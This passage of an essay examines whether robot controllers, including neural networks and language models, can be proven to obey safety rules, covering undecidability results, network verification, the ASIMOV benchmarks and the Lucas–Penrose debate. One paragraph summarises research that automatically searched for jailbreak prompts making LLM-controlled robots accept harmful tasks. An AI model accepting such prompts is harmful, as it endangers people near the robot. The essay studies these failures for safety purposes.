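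Asking the supplier for a proof might not always help either. Suppose every compliant program had a short certificate of compliance that an inspector could check quickly, and every violating program had a similar certificate of violation. Then the answer to every problem that computers can solve in exponential time would also have such a certificate, and nobody knows whether that is true.

Pérez-Acle applies the theorem to finite machines by setting $T = 2^m$, since a program with $m$ bits of memory that has not misbehaved within that many steps never will. He concludes that "finite does not mean feasible". The conclusion is probably right, but the theorem does not prove it for robots of that size. The program $d_T$ has to run the checker, which may take more than $m$ bits. If it does, a checker that judges only $m$-bit robots would never have to judge $d_T$. Proving that such a checker needs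 exponential time would settle a famous open question in computer science, whether every problem a computer can solve in a modest amount of memory can also be solved in a modest amount of time. Most specialists expect the answer to be no.

He does prove a memory limit for $m$-bit programs. If a checker needed much less memory than the programs it checks, one of those programs could run the checker inside its own memory and do the opposite of what the checker predicted. A checker that is always right must therefore use nearly $m$ bits of memory. The proof allows a shortfall from $m$ that grows with the length of the checker's code, so for a 300-bit robot the result may impose no limit.

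Melo and colleagues also write that checking a finite computer takes "a much larger computer", which would itself need a still larger one to check it. This is not true of memory. For a closed 300-bit robot, the checking computer needs 300 bits to hold the simulated state, about 300 more to count the steps, and room for its own program. For a robot with sensors, a search method that Walter Savitch published in 1970 needs on the order of $300^2$ bits, or about 11 kilobytes. A cheap computer has enough memory for either search, but in practice neither search would finish.

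### A theorem about all finite structures

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Undecidability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment*, calls designs that rely on finite, halting machines "a false refuge". His case rests on a theorem that the Soviet mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, and on a separate argument about systems that rewrite themselves.

Trakhtenbrot's theorem concerns finite structures. A structure is a set of objects with relations between them, such as the rooms of a ward and the relation "a door joins these two rooms". A first-order sentence makes a claim about the objects with words such as "every", "some", "and" and "not". For example, "every room has a door to some other room" is true of some wards and false of others. Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can list exactly the first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure, if the language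 includes at least one relation between pairs of objects.

The proof again starts from a Turing machine $M$. One can write a sentence $\varphi_M$ that describes a complete run of $M$. The objects serve as moments in time and as cells of the tape, and the relations record the machine's state, the position of its head and the symbol in each cell at each moment. The sentence requires that the run starts correctly, that each step follows the rule table, and that the machine reaches its halting state. If $M$ halts, its run provides a finite structure in which $\varphi_M$ is true. If $M$ never halts, no such structure exists. Therefore

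$$\neg\varphi_M \text{ is true in every finite structure} \iff M \text{ never halts.}$$

No algorithm can list every true claim about all finite structures, because it could then be used to confirm, for every program that runs forever, that it never stops, which is impossible. False claims are easier to detect, because an inspector can check the structures in order of size until one is a counterexample.

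Gumbau Mezquita concludes that Melo and colleagues have only moved the difficulty. An inspector can check any one finite system by exhaustive search, but no algorithm can decide which safety properties hold "across all possible finite hardware configurations". Both statements are correct. However, a hospital that buys one robot needs a certificate only for that robot, with the memory it has, so it does not matter to the hospital that a certificate for one structure "does not generalise", as he objects. His argument therefore does not affect Melo and colleagues' method for inputs of a fixed length.

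The theorem matters more to a supplier who wants to prove that a control program is safe with any amount of memory, on any ward, or in a fleet of any size. In 1986 Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved a closely related result, that no algorithm can decide in general whether a property holds for a system of $n$ finite-state processes for every $n$. Particular cases may still be easy to decide, such as a program that contains no unlock instruction. Setting a maximum, such as fifty robots in a fleet, makes the question finite again.

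His other reply is that even for one fixed finite system, no verifier can be sound, complete and fast for every rule in a sufficiently expressive language. He illustrates this with chess, where every position has a perfect answer but no one could examine all of the roughly $10^{44}$ positions. This adds little to the dispute, since Melo and colleagues had already called exhaustive checking intractable. His proof also assumes a negative answer to the open question about memory and time. That assumption rules out any method whose running time grows as a polynomial, such as $n^3$, but it does not support his claim to have ruled out every method faster than exponential.

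Gumbau Mezquita also makes a mistake about logic. In the June 2026 version he writes that first-order logic "does not contain PA" (Peano arithmetic). He infers that a designer must choose between first-order logic, which is too weak to describe a general AI system, and second-order logic, which can describe one but has no complete method of proof. But Peano arithmetic is a first-order theory, because its axioms are all first-order sentences, including infinitely many for proofs by induction.

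First-order axioms cannot describe the whole numbers uniquely, because other structures with additional, infinitely large "numbers" satisfy the same axioms. An engineer can still use Peano arithmetic to reason about programs, and a computer can check the proofs. Gödel's theorem applies directly to Peano arithmetic, so the mistake does not undermine Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that some true safety statements are unprovable.

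### Robots that move

Counting bits leaves out the robot's body and surroundings. Position, speed and battery charge vary continuously, so in the usual mathematical description each can take infinitely many values.

Continuous quantities can make some questions easier. The logician Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that decides every first-order statement about the real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and comparison. Gumbau Mezquita takes this as a sign that narrow AI systems, which he says work with such quantities, allow "tractable universal certification". But any algorithm for these statements takes exponential time on some of them. A robot also combines continuous motion with a program that makes one decision after another, and questions about such combined systems can again be undecidable.

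Engineers model such a robot as a hybrid automaton. It has a finite number of modes, such as "drive", "brake" and "wait", with a law of motion for each mode and conditions for switching between them. The basic safety question, called reachability, is whether the system can ever enter a forbidden state, such as touching a patient while moving. Thomas Henzinger, Peter Kopke, Anuj Puri and Pravin Varaiya proved in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (1995) that no algorithm can answer this question for all hybrid automata. The question remains undecidable even if the only continuous quantities are clocks that run at a constant rate and a single stopwatch that the program can pause.

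Proofs of this kind turn a continuous quantity into unlimited memory. A clock can store the whole number $n$ as a reading of $1/2^n$. Halving the reading adds one to $n$, and doubling it subtracts one. A finite program with two such counters can simulate any Turing machine if it can also test whether a counter is at zero. The finite memory of the robot's computer is then no protection, because the physical quantities serve as the Turing machine's tape.

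No real device could store numbers like this for long. A robot that used its position in metres would have to place itself to within less than the width of a proton to store the number 50, and to within about $5 \times 10^{-91}$ metres to store 300. In 1999 Martin Fränzle used the fact that such precision is unrealistic to prove a positive result for a broad class of hybrid automata whose continuous quantities stay within fixed bounds. An algorithm can settle whether such a system is safe whenever sufficiently small disturbances would not change the answer.

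The result depends on how one models the disturbances. Henzinger and Jean-François Raskin showed in 2000 that reachability can still be undecidable when the model merely treats similar enough motions as indistinguishable.

Sicun Gao, Soonho Kong, Wei Chen and Edmund Clarke took a related approach in 2014 for systems that run for a limited time and change modes a limited number of times. The user chooses a tolerance, and the algorithm reports either that the system is safe or that a disturbance within the tolerance would make it unsafe. Suppose the hospital robot must stay at least 50 centimetres from patients, and disturbances within the tolerance can change that distance by at most one centimetre. The algorithm must report that the robot is safe if its closest approach is 55 centimetres, and must report the danger if it is 45. At 50.4 centimetres both answers are true and the algorithm may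 return either, so it never has to determine whether a distance is exactly 50. The engineer may get a warning about a robot that would have stayed far enough away, and can respond by making it stop a little earlier.

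## Do heuristic and learned decision-makers escape the problem?

Few robots choose their actions by proof. Most rely on heuristics, which usually give a good answer but don't guarantee one, and many now rely on neural networks, which get their behaviour from training on examples. A heuristic that runs on a computer is still an algorithm, even though its answers may be wrong, so it computes a recursive function and the theorems about algorithms apply to it.

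### A rule of thumb that always gives an answer

Suppose the hospital robot must never pass within a metre of a person, and its programmers give it this rule for anything it meets in a corridor:

> Watch the object for two seconds. If it moves, treat it as a person and wait. If it stays still, treat it as furniture and drive past it, 20 centimetres away.

| Object in the corridor | What the robot does | Is that correct? |
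|---|---|---|
| Parked trolley | Drives past | Yes |
| Nurse walking | Waits | Yes |
| Curtain moving in a draught | Waits | No, it wastes time |
| Patient resting against the wall | Drives past | No, it breaks the rule |

The robot always decides in two seconds, and anyone with the sensor readings can work out the decision, so nothing here is undecidable. The rule fails because people sometimes stand still.

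Programmers can choose which mistake the robot makes more often. If it watches for ten seconds, it will mistake fewer patients for furniture but spend longer waiting in front of trolleys. If it treats every object as a person, it will never pass too close to anyone its sensors detect, but a parked trolley can block it all night.

Heuristics for checking programs work the same way. One example is the checker that simulates a program for a million steps and then reports "runs forever". It always finishes, so the halting proof shows that it is wrong about some program.

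Training doesn't change this. A trained network is a fixed list of numbers, called weights, and instructions for multiplying and adding them. If the robot keeps learning on the ward, the algorithm that adjusts the weights is also part of the program the inspector must check.

### Checkers that toss coins

A checker could also make random choices. Several of the earlier proofs use a program that predicts the checker's verdict and then does the opposite, but no program can predict a coin toss. Suppose a randomised checker finishes with probability 1 and, for every program, gives the right verdict on the drawer rule with probability at least two thirds. Repeating the check enough times and taking the majority verdict would then make the probability of error arbitrarily small.

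No such checker exists, because an ordinary algorithm could replace it. The algorithm runs the checker on every finite sequence of heads and tails, alternating between runs so that an endless one doesn't block the others. Whenever the checker reaches a verdict after using exactly $k$ tosses, the algorithm adds $2^{-k}$, the probability of that sequence, to the verdict's total. It stops when one verdict's total exceeds one half.

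For example, suppose the checker approves a program if the first toss is heads. If the first toss is tails, the checker tosses again, approving on heads and rejecting on tails. The total probability of approval is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 = \tfrac34$, so the algorithm approves.

The right verdict's total approaches at least two thirds, so it passes one half after finitely many sequences. The wrong verdict's total never exceeds one third. The algorithm therefore always finishes with the right verdict and decides the drawer rule for every program, which is impossible. A hostile program can use the same calculation to find the more likely verdict and do the opposite, even though it cannot predict the tosses.

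The argument works for any success probability above one half. It fails at exactly one half, which a checker can achieve by ignoring the program and tossing a coin. Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved the general result in 1956, provided that some algorithm can compute the coin's bias. A coin with a non-computable bias could supply information that no algorithm can.

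Randomness can still save time, and random tests can estimate how often a program fails, but neither gives a reliable answer for every program.

### Feed-forward networks

An inspector could in principle check a feed-forward network by trying every input, as Melo and colleagues suggest, but there is usually a better method. Many networks consist of units that compute $\max(0, z)$, where $z$ is a weighted sum of the values from the previous layer. Such a unit is "off" when $z$ is negative and "on" otherwise. For all inputs that produce the same pattern of on and off units, the network computes a single linear formula, and a standard algorithm can check whether any of those inputs makes the network break the rule. A network with $n$ units has at most $2^n$ patterns, so the question is decidable even for idealised real-valued inputs, where one pattern may cover infinitely many inputs.

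In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. This means that someone who finds a violation can demonstrate it quickly, but a method that was always fast would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. One of these problems asks for values of yes-or-no variables that satisfy a list of conditions such as "A, or not B, or C". A simple version of the proof turns a list of $m$ conditions on $n$ variables into a network with the output

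$$y = \sum_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(1-\max(0,\,1-a_j-b_j-c_j)\bigr)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|x_i-\tfrac12\bigr|.$$

Each $x_i$ lies between 0 ("no") and 1 ("yes"). $a_j$, $b_j$ and $c_j$ are the values of the three parts of condition $j$, with $1 - x_i$ standing for "not". The first sum reaches $m$ only if every condition holds. The second sum, which two units per variable can compute, reaches $n/2$ only if every $x_i$ is exactly 0 or 1. So $y$ can reach $m + n/2$ if and only if the conditions have a solution. If that output unlocked the medicine drawer, verifying the drawer rule would mean showing that the conditions have no solution.

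Katz and colleagues tested their program on 45 small networks for a prototype system that helps drones avoid collisions. Each network had 300 units and so up to $2^{300}$ regions, as many as the 300-bit robot has states. The program still proved several rules and found violations of others, although some checks ran out of time. It saved work by splitting a case in two only when necessary. For example, if a unit computes $\max(0, 2 - d)$ and the distance $d$ is between 3 and 5 metres, the unit always outputs 0, so the program doesn't need to split the case.

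Later verifiers rely much more heavily on such bounds and compute them on graphics processors. One of them, α,β-CROWN, won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2024. The competition has included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, but verifiers only had to determine whether small changes to one given picture could alter the network's classification. A positive result covers only that picture's close neighbours, so it doesn't guarantee that the network will correctly classify an image of the next patient a robot meets.

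Even with a larger computer, the inspector would still lack a specification. Proving that a network recognises every person requires a definition of which arrays of pixels show a person, and engineers train networks for this task because nobody can write that definition. The collision-avoidance networks were easier to specify because their inputs were five numbers, such as distances and speeds.

These proofs also depend on how the model treats numbers. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that a verifier could certify a network under exact arithmetic even though rounding errors on a real computer made the network give the wrong answer. For networks with smooth units such as the sigmoid, it is an open question whether verification over idealised real numbers is decidable. Omri Isac and colleagues linked this question in 2023 to one that Tarski left open about the exponential function.

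### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network feeds some of its values back as inputs for the next step, so it can run indefinitely. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in the 1990s that such a network can simulate any Turing machine if its values are fractions of unlimited precision.

The method stores a stack of bits in one number. Let $q = 0$ stand for the empty stack. To add a bit $b$ on top, replace $q$ with

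$$\frac{q}{4}+\frac{2b+1}{4}.$$

If the top bit is 0, $q$ lies between one quarter and one half, and if it is 1, $q$ is at least three quarters. The network can read the top bit by computing $4q - 2$ and replacing values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. To remove the bit, it computes $4q - (2b+1)$. Two such stacks can represent a tape, with one holding the symbols to the left of the head and the other holding those to the right. Siegelmann and Sontag built a universal machine this way with 886 units.

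The drawer rule is therefore undecidable for the class of all such networks. But each stored bit takes up two binary digits of $q$, so a standard 64-bit number, which keeps 53 significant binary digits, has room for only about 26 stored bits. A recurrent network on a real chip has finitely many states, so whether it obeys the rule is decidable in principle, as it is for any finite machine.

### Transformers

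Today's language models use transformers, networks that compare all parts of their input with one another in a fixed number of layers. A single pass always ends, but a language model makes a new pass for each token it writes. The model's computing power depends on how many tokens it may write and how precisely it stores numbers.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal study transformers whose numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Without intermediate text, these transformers can solve only problems that shallow circuits can solve. If they can first write text whose length is polynomial in the input's length, they can solve exactly the problems that computers can solve in polynomial time. The result also assumes a simplified form of attention, the operation that compares parts of the input.

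Even a language model that people have used in practice can be universal if there is no limit on the text. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), Dale Schuurmans, Hanjun Dai and Francesco Zanini expressed a universal Turing machine as 2,027 rules for rewriting text. They found one prompt with which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro applied every rule correctly. The model reads only a short stretch of text at a time, but its output goes to the end of a queue that it reads later, and this queue serves as the machine's tape. The result requires that the queue be unlimited and that the model always pick its most probable next token. Under those conditions, no algorithm can decide for every starting text whether the model will ever write "unlock".

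Some questions about a transformer are undecidable even when it is limited to a single pass. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2025), Marco Sälzer, Eric Alsmann and Martin Lange studied whether any input makes a given transformer answer "yes". For the hospital robot, the input might be a nurse's written instruction and "yes" an order to open the drawer. The question is undecidable if precision and instruction length are unlimited. Every run ends, as with the villain's railway controller, but there are infinitely many inputs to consider. The question becomes decidable when numbers have a fixed width, but answering it provably takes exponential time in some cases. Pascal Bergsträßer, Ryan Cotterell and Anthony Lin found in 2025 that verifying transformers in which each attention unit picks out a single position can take an exponential amount of memory.

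A deployed model uses fixed-width numbers and has a maximum input length, so an inspector would have only finitely many inputs to try. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{90}$ possible instructions of 18 tokens, about half the number of states of the 300-bit robot. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) lists an input limit of 128,000 tokens, including images and video, for the robot model of the same name. For models of this size, developers rely on tests.

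### Constitutions for robots

Some developers now write the rules for robots that use learned models in ordinary language. A robot constitution is a list of such rules, given to a language model with a description or picture of the situation. The model then judges whether an instruction is acceptable, much as Asimov's robots consult their Laws.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduces the ASIMOV benchmark to measure how well this works. Google DeepMind first released the benchmark in March 2025. The researchers used programs that generate text and images to produce 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions from real scenes and hospital injury reports. The alignment rate is the share of cases in which a model's judgement of what is desirable agrees with people's.

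Sermanet and colleagues also generated constitutions automatically, then had a model amend the rules to make them less blunt. For example, an amendment might change "never touch a patient" to "never touch a patient except to prevent a fall". They report that such amendments can bring a model's judgements closer to people's. The best generated constitution reached an alignment rate of 84.3 per cent and did better than no constitution or one written by people.

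This suggests that written rules are useful to a learned system, and that Clarke was right to expect a short list to need many qualifications. But even with the best constitution, about one judgement in six differed from people's.

### Knowing a danger and acting on it

A second version, described in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), tested more kinds of judgement on fewer, more carefully labelled cases. It used injury reports from about 100 American hospitals. One model turned each report into a scenario and a possible action, and a second criticised the draft until it was good enough. In one scenario, a three-year-old has put a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the proposed action is to tell the grandmother. The models being tested must judge which injury is likely, how severe it would be, how the action changes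 the risk, and how severe the likely injury would be after the action.

Five people answered the questions for each of 319 written scenarios, and the researchers discarded scenarios on which the raters disagreed too much. They also made 287 short videos and 164 images with a stated physical limit, such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg". For the images, a model had to point to objects that the robot could safely handle, and a single point on a forbidden object counted as a violation. The main results for the leading models of September 2025 were:

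| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Name the likely injury in a written scenario | 92.3% correct on average for the top three models |
| Recognise whether the injury would be severe | 88.7% correct on average for the same three |
| Judge how an action changes the risk | 74% correct for the top models |
| Judge how severe an injury would be after the action | 66% correct for the top models |
| Respect a physical limit when pointing at objects | Violations in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model |

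The models recognised dangers in text much better than they judged actions or kept to physical limits. They also recognised fewer dangers in video than in text, with a gap of 27 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 per cent for GPT-5. In another test, models had to find the last moment at which someone could have prevented an injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within half a second of the human raters in 56 per cent of videos, but a robot that reacts half a second after that moment is too late to prevent the injury.

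In one error from the paper, a model identified the danger but still chose the wrong object. The rule forbade touching anything hot from friction, and the picture showed a climbing rope with a smoking, glowing section. The model was supposed to point to things that were safe to touch. In its written reasoning, it correctly identified the hot section as forbidden, but it misread the request as one for objects that broke the rule and pointed to the glowing rope.

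Jindal and colleagues then trained a model on 200 further images to list every object, mark each as allowed or forbidden, and point only to the allowed ones. It broke the limits less often than any other model and handled the rope correctly. This shows that a little training on a rule can help considerably. But the 200 images came from the same process as the test images, so the result doesn't show how the model would do with a different kind of hazard.

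Google DeepMind announced a third version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, in July 2026 together with Gemini Robotics ER 2. ER 2 plans a robot's work and passes each step to a second model that moves the motors. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, the benchmark tests whether such a planner refuses tasks that break operating limits, stops the robot when hardware fails or a person comes too close, withholds tasks that the motor model probably cannot do, and asks for help when an instruction is unclear. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) calls ER 2 the company's safest robotics model so far at following safety constraints and responding to people nearby.

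Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the model also outperformed other leading models on those two tests. In a trial, it stopped a humanoid robot when a person was near and resumed work only once the area was clear. These are the developer's own results. The model card nevertheless forbids safety-critical uses, such as in healthcare or transport, so the hospital would not be allowed to use it to control the medicine drawer.

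Success at the task is an even weaker sign of safety. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SafeVLA-Bench* that common robot tests record only whether the robot finished its job. A robot arm can pass while pressing too hard, knocking other objects about or hitting itself. They therefore propose using existing simulations to check the whole movement for such faults.

### What a success rate supports

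An alignment rate of 84.3 per cent does not mean that a robot would break its rules 15.7 per cent of the time. The rate depends on the mix of questions, and benchmark designers deliberately include many rare dangers. Suppose a model has the following error rates in two kinds of situation:

| Situation | Share of the robot's work | Share of test questions | Wrong judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 99.9% | 50% | 0.01% |
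| Unusual | 0.1% | 50% | 30% |

The model would score about 85 per cent on the test but misjudge only 0.04 per cent of the situations in its work. It would misjudge a larger share on a ward with more unusual situations. Discarding questions on which raters disagree instead makes the model look more reliable than it is, because the score then leaves out the cases that people find hardest to judge.

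A test drawn at random from the robot's actual work would avoid both problems, but it would still reveal little about very rare failures. If a robot fails with probability $p$ on each shift, independently of the others, the chance of $n$ shifts without a failure is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5 per cent when $p$ is about $3/n$. A thousand shifts without a failure are therefore enough to claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the robot fails on fewer than three shifts in a thousand, but not that it fails on fewer than one in a million.

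Jindal and colleagues hope that such models will one day meet industrial standards such as ISO 13849-1. For industrial robots, designers often specify a level of that standard that requires a safety function to fail dangerously less than once in a million hours on average. To show this by trials alone, a single robot would have to run for three million hours, or about 340 years, without a dangerous failure. Engineers usually rely instead on failure data for individual parts and on designs that tolerate a fault, but no comparable data exist for the parts of a neural network.

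The calculation also assumes that nobody chooses the situations. If a deterministic model misjudges one picture, an attacker who finds it can show it to the robot repeatedly, and the robot will fail every time. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Alexander Robey and colleagues used a program to search for prompts that would make three language-model systems for robots accept harmful tasks. One of the systems controlled a commercial robot dog. The search often succeeded on every task they tried. Those models are now old, but a newer model's average score would not show that such prompts no longer exist.

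Training and written constitutions may still be worthwhile. Pérez-Acle accepts that they improve behaviour on the tasks developers train and test for, and says his theorems neither contradict this nor make a short constitution useless. The theorems concern a guarantee that covers every program, and an average score on test questions cannot provide one.

A proof cannot replace such tests either, because its conclusion is only as reliable as its axioms. If a camera recognises the nurses' badges, a proof can establish that the program unlocks the drawer only when the recognition software reports a badge, but trials are needed to measure how often that software mistakes a library card for a badge.

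## Would a decision-maker that no Turing machine can imitate be easier to guarantee?

The theorems about algorithms cover heuristics and neural networks that run on computers, but they would not apply directly to a non-recursive device, one whose responses no Turing machine could reproduce for every input. Some mathematicians and philosophers believe that the human mind is such a device. If engineers could build one into a robot, the robot's obedience would be harder to guarantee, because the inspector would face the same obstacle as before and lose a method that works on ordinary robots.

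### Turing's oracle machines

Turing described the standard model of a non-recursive machine in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939). He imagined having some unspecified means of solving a certain class of problems, "a kind of oracle as it were". An oracle machine follows a finite rule table like any other Turing machine, but it can also enter a special state in which the oracle answers the question written on the tape. The answer determines which of two states comes next. Turing said nothing about the nature of the oracle except that it "cannot be a machine".

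The problems Turing had in mind ask whether, for each whole number $x$, there is a whole number $y$ that passes a simple test. The rule that the hospital robot must eventually deliver every dose has this form, because it requires that for each request there is a time by which the robot has met it. An inspector with Turing's oracle could therefore determine, for every ordinary control program, whether it obeys the delivery rule. The drawer and confidentiality rules can also take this form, so the inspector could check those too.

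However, the halting problem returns when the machines under inspection can use the oracle as well. Fix any oracle $O$, and call a machine that can consult it an $O$-machine. Suppose that some $O$-machine $H$ always reports correctly whether a given $O$-machine stops on a given input. As in the original proof, we could then build a machine $Q$ that uses $H$ to find out whether a program stops on its own text, and does the opposite. $Q$ may consult the same oracle, so it can run $H$ and is itself an $O$-machine. But then

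$$Q \text{ stops on its own text} \iff H \text{ reports that it does not,}$$

so $H$ is wrong about $Q$.

Turing proved this for a slightly different question, whether an oracle machine prints infinitely many 0s and 1s. If an oracle machine could always determine this, another could list all the oracle machines that print infinitely many digits, and print the opposite of the $n$th machine's $n$th digit as its own $n$th digit. The new machine prints infinitely many digits, so it is on the list, say at number $K$. Its $K$th digit would then have to be the opposite of itself.

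A stronger oracle could settle the halting problem for all $O$-machines, but machines that consult the stronger oracle have a halting problem of their own, which it cannot settle. The same is true at every level, so no oracle can settle the halting problem for all the machines that can consult it.

### Inspecting a robot that has an oracle

Suppose the hospital robot can consult a halting oracle, which correctly reports whether a given ordinary program stops on a given input. An inspector without the oracle cannot decide for every such robot whether it obeys the drawer rule, because some of them never use the oracle and are in effect ordinary robots.

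The inspector also loses the ability to confirm every violation from the program. With an ordinary robot, he can run the program on a recording of sensor readings and wait for it to unlock the drawer wrongly. Now consider a robot with these instructions:

> Ask the oracle whether $M$ stops on $w$. If the answer is no, unlock the drawer without a badge.

This robot breaks the rule exactly when $M$ never stops, and no algorithm can confirm this for every such $M$. The inspector cannot simulate the robot because he cannot compute the oracle's answer. He could watch the real robot, but he would learn of the violation only when the drawer opened.

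The table shows what an inspector can do about the drawer rule from program texts alone, if he needs one method for all programs.

| Robot | Inspector | Can he confirm every violation? | Can he decide every case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | Yes | No |
| Ordinary | Has a halting oracle | Yes | Yes |
| Has a halting oracle | Ordinary | No | No |
| Has a halting oracle | Has the same oracle | Yes | No |

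The oracle helps the inspector only if he has it and the robot does not. An individual robot may still be easy to check, for example because its program contains no unlock instruction.

### The claim that minds are not machines

The best-known argument that people can do something no Turing machine can do is in the philosopher J. R. Lucas's *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961). He claims that any machine is a concrete version of a formal system, with its built-in assumptions as axioms and its operations as rules of inference. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, Gödel's method produces a formula that amounts to "this formula is unprovable in the system", which the machine cannot prove. He argues that people can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the formula is true, so the machine is not a complete model of a human mind.

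In *Minds, Machines and Gödel: a Retrospect*, Lucas (2003) acknowledges that Turing's theorem is easier to prove and applies more directly to machines. But he explains that Gödel's theorem gave him a formula that, if the system is consistent, is true as well as unprovable.

Lucas describes the argument as a game in which the mechanist, who believes that minds are machines, moves first by specifying a machine. Lucas then finds its Gödel formula. The mechanist may add that formula as an axiom, but the new machine has a Gödel formula too. The mechanist may even build in an operation that keeps adding such formulas, but the operation follows a finite rule, so this machine also has one. In his view, a randomising device does not help either, because a machine that acts at random does not convincingly imitate intelligence.

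The British mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In the second book, he concludes that mathematicians do not establish truths with an algorithm they could know to be sound. He thinks the brain must therefore use physical processes that no computer can simulate. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* (Calude, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) quotes his prediction that the theory physics needs will be "of an essentially non-computational character". He expects to find this theory in the gap between classical and quantum physics.

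### Do people know that they are consistent?

The main reply is that Gödel's theorem shows only that if a system is consistent, its Gödel formula is true. The system can prove this conditional too, so proving it gives people no advantage over the machine. To conclude that the formula is true, people must also know that the system is consistent, and a system that models everything a person can prove may be too complicated for anyone to tell. Lucas credits this objection to the logician Hartley Rogers, and also cites the philosopher Hilary Putnam's suggestion that people are inconsistent machines. An inconsistent system proves every formula, so Lucas could not find one that it fails to prove.

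He replies that human inconsistencies are mistakes, like the occasional malfunction of a machine. People withdraw a claim when they find that it contradicts another, whereas an inconsistent system would prove anything. He also considers a machine that hides its inconsistency by rejecting the longer of any two proofs whose conclusions conflict. He dismisses this rule as arbitrary, because the validity of a form of argument can't depend on whether we like its conclusion. Gödel's second theorem rules out only a formal proof of consistency within the system. In his view, a mind can step outside the system and assert its own consistency on informal grounds.

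These replies show that people try to be consistent and often have good reasons to believe they succeed, but not that such beliefs are always right. Lucas himself mentions naive set theory, which seemed obvious to mathematicians until they found a contradiction in it. Someone who had trusted that theory and applied Lucas's method to it would have declared its Gödel formula true. The formula was actually false, because the theory could prove every formula, including this supposedly unprovable one.

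Krajewski (1988), in *Did Gödel prove that we are not machines?*, argues that Lucas's reasoning begs the question and implies that Lucas is inconsistent. To see how both problems can arise, suppose someone affirms the Gödel formula of every machine. Some machines are inconsistent, so their formulas are false, and this can be proved in simple arithmetic by writing out the machine's proof of its formula. If he also accepts arithmetic, he has contradicted himself. He could avoid this by affirming only the formulas of consistent machines, but he would have to recognise which machines those are. No algorithm can do that for every machine, so he would be assuming the non-mechanical ability that he set out to prove.

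Lucas later replied that he need not recognise every consistent machine. He argued that the mechanist must first vouch for the proposed machine's consistency, because an inconsistent machine is not a serious model of a mind. But the mechanist can answer that nobody knows whether the machine is consistent. People may be machines whose reasoning is mostly reliable and whose consistency nobody can establish. Penrose found this implausible, but that is a judgement about psychology and evolution that Gödel's theorem does not support.

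Rapaport (2022) points out in *Will AI Succeed?* that no argument that thought is non-computable has won general acceptance, unlike the proof that no Turing machine can solve the halting problem. He is defending one side of a debate, but philosophers and logicians do still dispute Lucas's and Penrose's arguments.

### Gödel's more cautious conclusion

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel drew a weaker conclusion from his theorems. He argued that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are problems about whole-number solutions of polynomial equations that no human could ever solve.

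Sieg (2006), in *On mind & Turing's machines*, reconstructs the proof. Suppose that a Turing machine could list every axiom people can find evident, and that people reason from these axioms by mechanical rules. Everything people can prove would then make up a single formal system. If this system is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so people could not prove its consistency either. The statement that it is consistent translates into a problem about polynomial equations whose answer people could never prove.

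The second possibility would also limit what people can prove about robots. A hospital robot might be programmed to unlock the drawer only if it finds a contradiction in the system. If the system is consistent, the robot would obey the drawer rule forever, but no human could ever prove that it does.

Gödel favoured the first possibility because he believed that the human mind can in principle solve every such problem. He also concluded that the mind's work is more than the work of the brain. Sieg shows that this conclusion needs three controversial assumptions: that people can solve all these problems, that the brain is a machine with finitely many parts, and that every such machine is a Turing machine. Gödel also accepted that a machine might match human mathematical intuition without anyone being able to prove it, which is close to the mechanist's answer to Lucas.

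### Infallibility and intelligence

In a lecture to the London Mathematical Society in February 1947, Turing discussed an early form of the objection that Lucas later developed. In certain logical systems, no machine can sort the provable formulas from the unprovable ones, so a machine built for this task must sometimes fail to answer. According to the objection, a mathematician would look for new methods and eventually reach a decision.

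Turing asked for "fair play" for the machine. Its designers could let it occasionally give a wrong answer instead of sometimes giving no answer, just as mathematicians make mistakes when they try new techniques. He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He added that the theorems do not limit how intelligent a machine can be if it is not expected to be infallible.

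Turing used "infallible" to describe a machine that answers every question correctly. A machine can also avoid errors by sometimes declining to answer, as a sound verifier does. Turing preferred occasional wrong answers because he wanted a machine that could discover mathematics, but a hospital would prefer refusals from the controller of its medicine drawer. His remark does not imply that an intelligent robot must break its rules, because a robot that makes mistakes about theorems may still be unable to open the drawer without a badge.

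In 1950 Turing returned to the objection and replied that people make mistakes too. In a passage that Lucas quotes, he added that someone who catches out a machine has scored a "petty triumph" over that one machine, not over all machines at once. Lucas answered that he was trying to show that minds and machines differ, not to compare their merits, so he needed only one thing, however trivial, that a mind can do and the proposed machine cannot.

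The philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied in 1962 with, roughly, the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Other people can see that it is true, but Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it. So the same kind of difference exists between Lucas and other people, and it does not show that they have a different sort of mind.

### More power is not more obedience

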